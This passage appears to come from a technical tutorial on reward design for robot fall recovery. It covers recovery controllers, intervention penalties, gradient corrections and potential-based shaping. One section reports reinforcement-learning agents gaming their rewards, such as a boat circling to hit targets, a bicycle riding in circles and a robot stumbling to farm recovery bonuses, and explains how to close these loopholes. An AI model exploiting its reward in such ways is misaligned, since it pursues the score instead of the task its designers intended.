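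Smoother commands also make a controller less sensitive to latency, but penalising abrupt movement in the reward can be unreliable. Duburcq and colleagues found that a controller trained with such a penalty still responds jerkily whenever this makes a fall less likely. They instead changed the training algorithm to penalise differences between the controller's average commands in successive states and in similar states. For successive states, they penalised the size of the change rather than its square, so that a brief, strong correction after a push would not be penalised too heavily. This removed harmful vibrations while still allowing fast steps, and the controller's final reward was no lower.

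## Handing trouble to a separate recovery controller

In this design, a main controller does the task, such as walking, and a recovery controller brings the robot back when something goes wrong. A rule decides at each step which one acts. The designer can then write separate rewards, one only for the task and one only for recovery. In a simple case, the recovery controller that Azulay and colleagues tested on a real G1 stayed off until the robot had tilted by 20 degrees.

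The design is particularly useful when a real robot has to learn a new skill, because the random actions that help it learn also make it fall. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used it to teach four-legged robots to walk with less energy, to walk with their left and right feet close together (the "catwalk"), to balance on two diagonally opposite legs, and to pace, moving both legs on one side together. They started with a simulated 24 kg Unitree Laikago, then taught every skill except pacing to a real 12.7 kg Unitree A1.

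### Choosing the trigger set

The trigger set contains the states in which the recovery controller takes over. On the simulated Laikago, any one of these conditions was enough:

| Measurement | Recovery controller takes over |
|---|---|
| Height of the body | below 0.40 m or above 0.55 m |
| Sideways or forward tilt | above 0.26 radians (15 degrees) |
| Sideways speed | above 0.5 m/s |
| Speed of sideways tilting | above 0.5 radians per second |

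The robot failed when its body height fell below 0.1 metres, so the recovery controller had some time to act. Yang and colleagues chose the initial limits by keeping the capture point within 0.15 metres on the Laikago and 0.1 metres on the A1. A Laikago standing 0.45 metres high and moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second has its capture point 0.11 metres away, by the formula given earlier. The researchers then adjusted the limits on the real A1 by running a random policy and checking that the recovery controller could prevent falls.

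The right trigger set depends on the recovery controller. A state can lie inside the viability kernel, so that some controller could save the robot, and still be too difficult for the one that the designer has. Triggering early avoids this problem but interrupts harmless movements, including some that the main controller needs for its task. Yang and colleagues measured this on the catwalk by tightening the limits on sideways speed and tilting speed:

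| Both speed limits | Falls | Uses of the recovery controller | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.375 | 313 | 141,488 | 1,525 |
| 0.25 | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

Halving the limits reduced falls by 18%, but it more than doubled interventions and cut the reward by more than half. Each setting had five runs, and the number of falls varied enough between runs that the reduction could be due to chance, though the loss of reward is too large to be explained that way.

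### Handing control back

The simplest rule returns control as soon as the robot leaves the trigger set. The robot may still be close to the edge, however, and the main controller may steer it straight back in. Yang and colleagues therefore used a simplified model of the robot to predict the next w steps under the main controller. Once an intervention has started, the recovery controller gives up control only if the current state and all the predicted states are outside the trigger set:

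$$s_t,\ \hat s_{t+1},\ \dots,\ \hat s_{t+w} \notin C_{\text{tri}}$$

The prediction plays the same role as a hold time, except that the designer checks the hold in a model instead of waiting for it. It applies only to handing control back, so the main controller can still come close to the trigger set during normal operation. One predicted step covers 0.016 seconds, and the catwalk results were:

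| Steps predicted (w) | Time covered | Falls | Uses of the recovery controller | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 | 0.08 s | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 | 0.16 s | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 15 | 0.24 s | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 20 | 0.32 s | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

Predicting 20 steps ahead instead of none reduced falls by 63% and reward by only 6%. On this task, a stricter hand-back rule prevented falls with much less loss of reward than a larger trigger set. The benefit depends on the model, though, because the prediction doesn't include new pushes and the model's errors build up more over a longer horizon.

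The real A1 could not compute these predictions fast enough, so Yang and colleagues set w to zero on that robot and let each intervention last one second.

### Separate rewards and the intervention penalty

Yang and colleagues trained the simulated recovery controller under random pushes with the reward

$$r = e - \lVert m - m^* \rVert$$

Here e is a survival bonus and m is a list of ten measurements: the body's height, its speed in three directions, its roll, pitch and heading, and how fast each of these angles is changing. The target m* has a height of 0.45 metres and zero for everything else. At every step, the formula subtracts the distance from this still, level posture. It contains no delay penalty or recovery bonus, although Google Research's post about this work describes a reward for reaching stability as soon as possible. The formula rewards speed only indirectly, because a quick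 recovery usually loses less reward than a slow one. Like other penalties on distance, it can even favour a slow recovery that stays close to the target.

The formula adds quantities in different units, which affects what the controller learns to correct first. A body that is 5 centimetres too low reduces the reward by 0.05 per step, while one moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second reduces it by 0.5. Both deviations are just large enough to trigger an intervention, but the reward penalises the sideways movement ten times as heavily.

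If the recovery controller always rescues the robot without a penalty to the main controller, the main controller has little incentive to avoid the trigger set. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted an intervention penalty of 1 from the main controller's reward for each step on which the recovery controller acted.

This penalty sets how much help the main controller should accept. Suppose a careful gait earns 1 per step, while a faster gait earns 1.2 but leaves a fraction f of the steps to the recovery controller. If the task reward continues during interventions, the faster gait has the higher return when

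$$1.2 - zf > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad f < \frac{0.2}{z}$$

where z is the intervention penalty. With a penalty of 1, the faster gait is worthwhile even if the recovery controller acts on almost a fifth of all steps. With a penalty of 4, the limit is 5%.

The intervention penalty applies at each step of trouble, as a delay penalty does, but it penalises the main controller while the recovery controller is moving the robot. The main controller can lower the total penalty by getting into trouble less often, or by ending up in states that are easier to recover from. It can't make the recovery controller act faster once an intervention has started.

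Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, tried three sizes of intervention penalty on a simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot. They used a simpler hand-back rule than Yang and colleagues did:

| Intervention penalty | Falls in training | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,651 | 2,056 |
| 1 | 4,573 | 1,977 |
| 3 | 2,314 | 2,513 |

The largest penalty gave the fewest falls and the highest reward, so a value of 1 is not a safe default. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a weaker recovery controller, none of the three values produced a useful main controller.

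### Falls in simulation and on a real robot

Yang and colleagues report that their method had 48.6% fewer falls on average across their simulated tasks than the methods they compared it with, with similar or higher rewards. One of those methods used a single controller with a failure penalty. Finding a penalty that balanced falls against reward took considerable effort, and a designer choosing P faces the same difficulty.

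Their method still produced falls in 2.5% of the 13,600 training episodes on the catwalk, 7.2% on two-leg balance and 9.5% on pacing. They attribute part of the pacing result to the intervention itself, because the recovery controller walks with a different gait and the abrupt switch made the robot wobble.

On the real A1, the results were:

| Skill | Training time | Falls | Share of steps under the recovery controller | Result |
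|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 min | 0 | 20% at first, almost 0 at the end | 34% less energy than a normal trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at first, then lower | feet 40.9% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | fewer than 5 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | up to 4 jumps in a row, compared with 2 |

The abstract gives a total of 115 minutes, slightly more than the sum of the three runs. The robot learned two of the skills from scratch but started two-leg balance with a policy from simulation. At the end of that run, the recovery controller was still acting on two thirds of the steps, so the main controller was far from being able to balance the robot alone.

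These runs are good evidence that a recovery controller can prevent falls while a robot learns, but not that the recovery reward helps, because Yang and colleagues didn't use the controller they had trained with that reward. They found that a conventional controller, which plans forces with a model, worked better on the real robot after they had tuned it in simulation. They suggest that it transferred better because it had fewer adjustable settings.

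### Predicting failure with a neural network

Hand-written limits are practical for height and tilt, but hard to write for a robot that works from camera images. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, let a safety critic decide instead. Theirs estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation, such as hitting an obstacle:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = E\left[\sum_{k\ge 0} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, c_{t+k}\right]$$

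Here c is 1 on the step when a violation happens and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first violation. At each step, the main controller proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery controller acts instead. Because the critic estimates risk from both the state and the proposed action, the recovery controller can step in before the robot makes a dangerous move. The main controller regains control when it proposes an action whose estimated risk is below the threshold.

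The discount factor, γ, affects how early the recovery controller takes over. A violation certain to occur in k steps has an estimated risk of γ<sup>k</sup>. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a risk threshold of 0.3, the recovery controller takes over at most 11 steps before the violation, or 0.22 seconds at 50 commands a second. With a factor of 0.8, it takes over at most 5 steps before. A higher discount factor gives more warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spreads the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

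Their recovery controller learns to choose actions with the lowest estimated risk. This objective does not reward a quick return to the task. The critic and the recovery controller both start from recorded examples of violations, and training continues to update them. In a simulated task where an arm extracts a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance.

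Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. It scored 3 times as high on a real surgical research robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. These were navigation and manipulation tasks, so the robot could often stop safely, unlike a robot that is losing its balance.

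When Yang and colleagues tried a version of Recovery RL on the simulated catwalk, the robot fell 603 times, used the recovery controller 485,633 times and earned a reward of only 894. On the real A1, it didn't fall during the first batch of training, but the recovery controller acted on 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for their own method. They explain that the critic in this version overestimated the danger of ordinary movements because it had learned from a policy that deliberately sought failures. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to train a critic than about learned critics in general.

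The recovery controller may also fail to get the robot out of danger that the critic correctly predicted. In most of the tasks that Thananjeyan and colleagues studied, the critic had already handed control to the recovery controller when a violation occurred. They suggest that the critic's warning could be used to call a human supervisor instead.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, trained a failure predictor for one particular main controller. Their Go1 runs among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. After training the main controller, they recorded 200,000 simulated episodes and used them to estimate a value V with the property

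$$V(s) = \max\{\zeta(s),\ \min\{\ell(s),\ V(s')\}\}$$

Here ζ is positive when the robot collides, ℓ is zero or negative when it has reached its goal, and s′ is the next state under the main controller. V is zero or negative only if the robot will reach the goal without colliding first. The recovery controller takes over when the estimate reaches −0.05, which leaves a small margin for error.

The robot then searches for a velocity and turning rate that take it as close as possible to the goal while keeping the estimate below −0.05. The recovery controller's job is to reach this target quickly. The main term of its reward, for each step, is

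$$10\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v-v^*\rVert^2}{0.5^2}\right)$$

where v is the robot's horizontal velocity and v* the target. It also earns 5 for staying in operation and loses reward for a wrong turning rate or an unsuitable posture. As in the work of Yang and colleagues, a slow response costs reward without an explicit delay penalty. When the velocity is 2 metres per second from the target, however, the velocity term is almost zero, and braking slightly hardly changes it. Training helped to overcome this by starting episodes at random speeds, some of them already close to the target. He and colleagues also allowed the knees to touch the ground, so that the robot could brake harder.

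The value V predicts whether the main controller will fail, but not whether the recovery controller can still save the robot, so the warning could come too late if the recovery controller is weak. The prediction also goes out of date when the main controller changes, so the method suits a finished main controller better than one that is still learning.

### When the controllers work against each other

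In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) used a safety critic in a similar way and found that the robot could get stuck switching between the two controllers. Their simulated robot had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. When an obstacle lay directly in the way, the main controller drove the robot towards the target and the recovery controller drove it back. The robot could move back and forth like this at the edge of the trigger set, sometimes even after training had finished. A stricter hand-back rule would reduce the switching, but it wouldn't teach the main controller to go round the obstacle.

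Wang and colleagues gave the main controller an auxiliary reward for agreeing with the recovery controller:

$$b(s,a) = \alpha\, f\big(Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big)\; a\cdot a_{\text{rec}}$$

The function f is near 0 when the estimated risk is low and near 1 when it is high. The dot product is positive when the proposed action a points in roughly the same direction as the recovery action, and negative when it points the other way. The constant α sets the size of the reward. They tried two versions of f, and then tested the trained main controllers with the recovery controller switched off:

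| Training | Task reward | Safety cost | Reward divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery controller | 22.1 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| Recovery controller only | 23.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| With auxiliary reward, first version | 22.2 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| With auxiliary reward, second version | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

The auxiliary reward reduced the cost by 28% to 46%, with a small loss of task reward. During training, when the recovery controller was still on, it improved the average ratio of reward to cost by only about 4%. Its benefit was therefore mostly that the main controller needed less help. The recovery controller still had to intervene for safety early in training.

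The formula has two weaknesses that a designer should correct before using it for balance. First, a dot product rises with the size of the action, so the highest reward goes to the strongest action in the right direction, even if the recovery controller would have acted gently. Second, the robot can earn the positive part of the reward only while it is in danger, which gives it an incentive to stay there.

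### Learning when to hand control back

*RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2024) let the recovery controller decide when to return control. The main controllers were conventional programs that a robot arm ran in sequence, for example to pick up a box, move it and place it on a shelf. A hand-written detector started the recovery controller when the arm measured too much force. The recovery controller could then make a small movement or hand over to any of the main controllers.

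A handover ended the recovery episode. The simulator then ran the rest of the task, and the reward was 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise. A state therefore counts as recovered if a main controller can finish the task from it, so the designer doesn't have to define a safe set. Discounting is the only incentive for speed.

Vats and colleagues compared this with two alternatives that used the same sparse reward. One tried to reach states that a classifier, trained in advance, had marked as suitable for a handover. The other had no handover actions at all and had to finish the task by itself. The overall success rates, averaged over five runs, were:

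| Task | Main controllers only | Learned handover | Handover states learned in advance | No handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving bread between bins | 70% | 90% | 76% | 70% |
| Box onto a shelf | 51% | 83% | 56% | 52% |
| Box onto a cluttered shelf | 38% | 57% | 43% | 41% |

The learned handover also led to a solution the designers had not planned. After a collision twisted the box in the gripper, the robot moved its arm deeper into the shelf and then started the placing program, which straightened the box by pushing it against the back of the shelf. A classifier trained on normal runs would probably have rejected that state, since normal runs start the placing program outside the shelf.

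On a real arm, the controller recovered in 14 of 15 trials with three objects, although it had trained only with a simulated box. The method needs a good simulator, a detector that stops the arm before the damage is permanent, and main controllers that work reliably from some reachable state. A falling robot can't pause while a detector responds, so these results don't apply directly to balance.

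### How interventions affect policy-gradient learning

PPO and other policy-gradient algorithms make an action more likely when its return is higher than expected. This update is valid only if the controller in training chose the action, but during an intervention the recovery controller chooses it.

Suppose in some state the main controller would step carefully with probability 0.1 and lunge with probability 0.9. The recovery controller always steps carefully, and one recovery turns out better than expected by an amount A. If a single parameter sets the main controller's preference for the careful step, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.9 for the careful step and −0.1 for the lunge. Recording the careful step as the main controller's own action changes the parameter in proportion to 0.9A, even though the main controller had no influence on the outcome. With perfect estimates of the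 expected return, these changes would cancel over many recoveries. Real estimates have errors, so a bias remains. Because one neural network usually covers all states, this bias can also change how the main controller behaves when nothing is wrong.

The usual correction, importance sampling, weights each step by how likely the main controller was to choose the action, relative to the controller that did choose it. The ratio is undefined if the recovery controller always makes the same choice from a continuous range of actions. Daneshmand and colleagues instead leave the recovery steps out of the gradient:

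$$\nabla J = E\left[\sum_{t:\ \text{main controller acts}} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; G\right]$$

Here π is the main controller's policy and G is the return of the whole episode, including its interventions. They prove that this is the correct gradient for the two controllers working together, as long as the trigger set and the recovery controller don't depend on the parameters being trained. The practical algorithm, SafeExplorer, adds PPO's usual approximations, so the proof does not cover it completely.

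Two earlier papers, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Thananjeyan and colleagues, avoided part of the problem by recording the action that the main controller proposed. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the robot rarely succeeded without this step. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that recording the proposed action still causes bias when combined with a method like PPO. But for a basic policy gradient with a trigger that depends only on the state, the average effect in the example is 0.1 × 0.9A − 0.9 × 0.1A = 0, so the recorded proposals add noise but no bias.

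SafeExplorer changes three other parts of training. The trigger set starts large and shrinks as the main controller improves. The main controller learns to imitate the recovery controller, but only from interventions that succeeded. Finally, the algorithm calculates the value of an intervention directly from its outcome. Recovery steps earn no reward, so a successful intervention of k steps is worth γ<sup>k</sup> times the value of the state in which the main controller takes over again. On the Ant, interventions lasted 159 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, an intervention of that length is worth about a fifth of that state's value. This discounting acts as a strong intervention penalty, even though the designer never set one.

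Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method ten times on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. The average numbers of falls over the whole of training were:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a recovery controller | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted to PPO | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Intervention penalty of 1, adapted from Yang and colleagues | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
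| CPO, with a limit on falls | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, with a limit on falls | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO on the three robots, with similar or higher rewards. The two constrained methods did as well on HalfCheetah but exceeded their own limits on the other robots. The adapted versions of the older methods left out important parts of the originals, including Recovery RL's safety critic and the prediction that Yang and colleagues used before handing control back. The table therefore doesn't show how the complete methods would have performed.

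Correcting the gradient was not enough by itself. On HalfCheetah, a version with only this change earned the lowest reward of all versions tested. Adding imitation of successful recoveries raised the reward by 2,524 on the Ant and 1,036 on the Go1. Imitation mattered most on the Ant, where 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall, so a main controller that relied on rescue would keep falling.

### Two controllers or one reward

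A separate recovery controller makes the rewards easier to write, because the designer doesn't have to weigh a fall against task reward. Thananjeyan and colleagues found their method less sensitive to its settings than methods that put a penalty in the reward. The designer still has to trade safety against performance, now through the trigger limits, the hand-back rule and the intervention penalty, and the catwalk results show how much these choices can worsen the outcome. Limits on tilt and speed are at least easier to check on a robot than a failure penalty of 50 or 500.

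Daneshmand and colleagues trained their recovery controller in advance, with 168 falls on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on the Ant and 5,469 on the Go1. When these falls are counted, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO shrinks to factors of 21, 2 and 2.8. Falls in simulation damage nothing, and several tasks can share one recovery controller, so the full count matters most for robots that must learn to recover on hardware. But a controller trained in simulation may transfer badly, as Yang and colleagues found.

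A poor recovery controller can be worse than none. On the Ant, both adapted methods fell more often than PPO with no recovery controller. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the main controller from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing the recovery controller before training the main one, by starting it in states that would trigger it and counting how often it saves the robot. In a similar test with states from trained main controllers, the recovery controller succeeded 70% to 91% of the time on the Ant and 97% to 100% on the other two robots.

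The main controller may also still need the recovery controller after training. On the Go1, interventions still took up about 5% of steps at the end of training, and the reward fell when Daneshmand and colleagues switched the recovery controller off. The robot therefore needs both controllers in normal use, and a fault in the trigger can leave it without protection.

When a humanoid has less than half a second to respond to a push, switching controllers could also waste time or start a new wobble. The single controller that Poddar and colleagues trained for the H1-2 avoids the switch, but a designer who later changes its task has to retrain recovery as well. A separate recovery controller is most attractive when a robot must learn several tasks on real hardware and already has a reliable way to regain its balance.

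## Recovery bonuses that can be earned again and again

A controller that both walks and recovers can cause the disturbances it earns a bonus for correcting. In the earlier examples, the episode ended when the robot recovered, so it could earn the bonus only once. In practice the episode usually continues, because the robot has to keep walking and may be pushed again. It can then earn the bonus after every recovery, including recoveries from stumbles it causes itself, so training can favour stumbling.

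Suppose the recovery bonus B is 10, the penalty c for each step that begins outside the safe set is 1, and the robot can leave the safe set in one step and return in two. The first step begins inside the set, so its reward is 0. The second step has a reward of −1, and the third has a reward of 10 − 1 = 9. The robot earns 8 from this three-step stumble, whereas it would earn nothing by standing safely for the same three steps. In ten seconds at 50 commands a second, it has time for 166 stumbles, which earn 1,328 in total.

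The failure penalty prevents this only if stumbling is risky. If a fraction q of stumbles end in a fall, a stumble still raises the expected return when

$$q < \frac{B-2c}{B+P}$$

With P = 50, the limit is about 13%. For a robot that falls in 1% of its stumbles, P would have to exceed 790 for stumbling to reduce its expected reward, and for one that falls in 0.1%, P would have to exceed 7,990. A robot therefore gains more from the loophole as it gets better at recovering.

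A hold time may remove the incentive to stumble, depending on when the delay penalty stops. Suppose the robot must stay in the safe set for ten more steps before it earns the bonus. If the penalty stops when the robot enters the set, the stumble still earns a net reward of 8, though it now takes 13 steps. If the penalty continues until the hold ends, the robot incurs it 12 times and the net reward is −2. The choice of when to stop the penalty did not affect the comparison between fast and slow recoveries.

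### Bicycles, boats and robots

The best-known example of a similar loophole comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the controller for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest. Randløv and Alstrøm add that circles of a certain size are physically very stable for a bicycle, which probably helped training to settle on them.

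In the presentation *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of states with a goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 in total and a step back gives −1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, enough of these trips will outweigh any reward for reaching the goal.

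OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people see the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained a controller on these points, and it steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

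In other examples, an agent undoes a result so that it can achieve it again. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical football player that is rewarded for touching the ball and might touch it, move away and touch it again instead of trying to win. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and may therefore make new ones. A robot rewarded for each recovery has almost the same incentive to stumble.

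In 2004, a Lego Mindstorms robot rewarded for staying on a marked path learned to zigzag slowly backwards so it could drive along the first straight stretch again. In the video game Road Runner, researchers have repeatedly seen trained controllers get the character killed near the end of the first level, which lets them replay it for more points.

No published study appears to document a robot that stumbled or fell on purpose to earn a recovery reward. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the nearest case. A simulated humanoid that was rewarded for bracing with its arms pushed them straight against the ground, which would probably break a real robot's joints. This behaviour exploits a safety reward, but not by earning it repeatedly.

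The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, since researchers usually publish the reward that worked. The falling study is an exception, and reports that most of the other rewards the researchers tried led to exploits. The design of published recovery rewards may better explain the lack of reports, since few of them give a bonus at the moment of recovery. The posture rewards for the H1-2 and the G1 in *RecoverFormer* lower the robot's reward after a stumble until it is upright again. A reward for upward speed is more vulnerable, because a robot could earn it by bobbing up and down if no other term penalised sinking.

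### Why potential-based terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

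Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds for any scores the designer chooses and any probabilities of moving between states, so it covers robots that slip or receive random pushes. They also proved a converse: any change to the reward other than this one, multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, or adding a constant can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

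To see why the terms cancel, add them up along a path through states s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub> and so on up to s<sub>N</sub>, with the usual discounting:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each score in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last scores remain. If the path is a loop, s<sub>N</sub> is the same state as s<sub>0</sub>, so the total is zero without discounting. With discounting, the total is still zero if the loop starts in a state with a score of 0.

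A loop that starts elsewhere leaves a remainder, but the robot can't gain an advantage from it. Suppose a disturbed state has a score of −10 and γ is 0.99. Waiting there for one step earns −9.9 + 10 = 0.1. Waiting forever earns 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, the same as returning immediately to a safe state with a score of 0. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the general result that if the scores are bounded and the episode never ends, the final term shrinks to zero, so the extra return is −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>) for every policy.

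The proof that Klassen presents follows the same idea for single decisions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It equals the expected reward R for the step plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = E\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

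This is the equation that the optimal values must satisfy under the new reward, so each new value is the old one minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. The value of any fixed policy also falls by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

### Charging for leaving the safe set

To apply this to the stumbling robot, give every state in the safe set a score of 0 and every disturbed state a score of −10, and remove the old bonus. Returning still pays 10, but leaving now costs 10. Without discounting, the rewards for one stumble are:

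| Step | With the bonus | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leaves the safe set | 0 | −10 |
| Robot is still disturbed | −1 | −1 |
| Robot returns | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 8 | −2 |

Only the two delay penalties remain, so the robot loses 2 by stumbling and does better by standing still. With γ = 0.99, the robot loses 9.9 by leaving, earns 0.1 while it stays disturbed and earns 10 by returning. After discounting, these three amounts also add up to zero.

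The scores can also guide the robot through a long recovery. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if Φ(s) equalled the optimal value of each state, which suggests using a rough estimate of that value. For recovery, the designer could set the score to −c times the estimated number of steps until the robot is safe. A robot about to stand up would then score higher than one on its back, and one that has rolled over could score higher than one that has not. Bobbing up and down would earn nothing overall, because the robot would lose any gain when it went back down.

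### Simpler repairs

The designer could instead drop the bonus and keep only the delay and failure penalties. A stumble then loses 2, as it does with the scores. This removes very little pressure for speed, but the robot no longer loses a bonus when it falls. In the running example without discounting, the careful step has a return of −6 and the lunge has an expected return of −2 − 0.1P. The lunge is better while P is below 40, compared with 30 when the bonus was 10. Adding the dropped bonus to the failure penalty restores the old balance between the two actions.

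A bonus given only once per episode does not work as well. The robot could earn it by deliberately stumbling at the start, which discounting would favour. It would then earn no bonus for recovering from a real push.

Another repair is to pay once for each disturbance that the robot did not cause. A simulator can record each push and make one bonus available. The part of the algorithm that estimates returns should then receive this record, because the same posture is worth more when a bonus is available. The details matter, as the following comparison shows:

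| Reward | Stumble without a push | Push moves the robot out, and it returns in two steps | Robot absorbs the push inside the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for every return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Scores of 0 and −10 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Penalties only | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bonus once per push, for returning | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| Bonus once per push, for being safe afterwards | −2 | 8 | 10 |

If the robot earns the bonus only by returning to the safe set, it gets more reward by letting the push move it out than by resisting. It could also absorb the push, then stumble out of the safe set and return to earn the bonus. The last version avoids both problems by giving the bonus if the robot is in the safe set at a fixed time after each push, whether or not it ever left.

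Slips are harder to classify than pushes, because the controller can cause a slip by stepping badly. A disturbance is easiest to classify when it happens while the controller has no influence. *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2023) trains a controller that takes over after another controller detects a fall. At the start of each training episode, the motors are off and the rewards for recovery and smooth behaviour are zero, so the recovery controller can't earn more by causing the fall.

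Penalties alone are usually the best starting point for a hand-written recovery reward. They close the loophole without recording what caused a disturbance, and they leave fewer numbers to choose. If training then makes too little progress, the designer can add potential-based scores. A bonus for each push is harder to justify, since it needs extra bookkeeping and a larger failure penalty can replace its effect on risk.

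### What the theorem does not cover

Under the theorem, the best policy for the original reward remains the best, even if that reward is wrong. If a designer keeps the bonus of 10 for every return and adds the scores, the scores contribute nothing around the loop, so the stumble still nets 8.

The same limitation applies to the boat. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. But according to OpenAI, those points were the game's own score, and the game did not directly reward progress around the course. Making the points potential-based would have stopped the boat from earning reward by circling, but the controller would also have needed a reward for finishing the race.

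Scores can also change which policy is best when episodes end, because the sum of the extra rewards contains the term γ<sup>N</sup>Φ(s<sub>N</sub>), which depends on where the robot finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a score of 10, and the other has no reward and a score of 1,000. From a starting state with a score of 0, the robot receives a total of 100 + 10γ for reaching the first and 1,000γ for reaching the second, so the worse outcome gives more total reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

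Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the last step, but this doesn't solve the problem because the states just before the end can have equally misleading scores. The solution is to set the final state's score to zero, even when a time limit stops the episode and whatever state the robot is in. If a neural network produces the scores, the designer has to set this zero separately, because the network may give the final state any value.

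With a final score of zero, a robot that falls from a disturbed state earns 10 at the moment of failure, because its score rises from −10 to 0. This only returns the 10 it lost when it left the safe set, and the failure penalty still applies in full. If the designer leaves the score at −10 instead, the total penalty for each fall is 10 more than P. That may be acceptable, but it changes the trade-off between falling and delay. Episode endings can also create other loopholes, such as letting a robot escape further penalties by ending the episode.

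Finally, the original theorem assumes that the scores stay fixed during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods that adjust the extra reward as the controller learns. According to the review, the relationship between the speed of these adjustments and the stability of learning is still unresolved. In practice, an algorithm may reuse stored rewards that it calculated from old scores, and these no longer cancel exactly against rewards calculated from new ones.

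### Equivalent rewards can train differently

Two rewards with the same best policy can produce different trained controllers. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) notes that learners with and without potential-based terms eventually reach the same policies but behave differently during training. Wiewiora explains this difference in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For several algorithms that learn Q-values, adding the potential-based terms has the same effect on learning as using Φ for the initial estimates. A good choice of Φ therefore gives the algorithm a head start, but a bad one adds errors that it has to correct.

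Discounting can also weaken a robot's immediate incentive to recover. With γ = 0.9, waiting in a disturbed state with a score of −10 earns 1 per step from the scores, which exactly cancels a delay penalty of 1. The best policy is still to return, but an untrained controller no longer receives a net penalty at each step and has to discover the reward for returning. At γ = 0.99, the net penalty for waiting is 0.9 per step, so the problem is much smaller.

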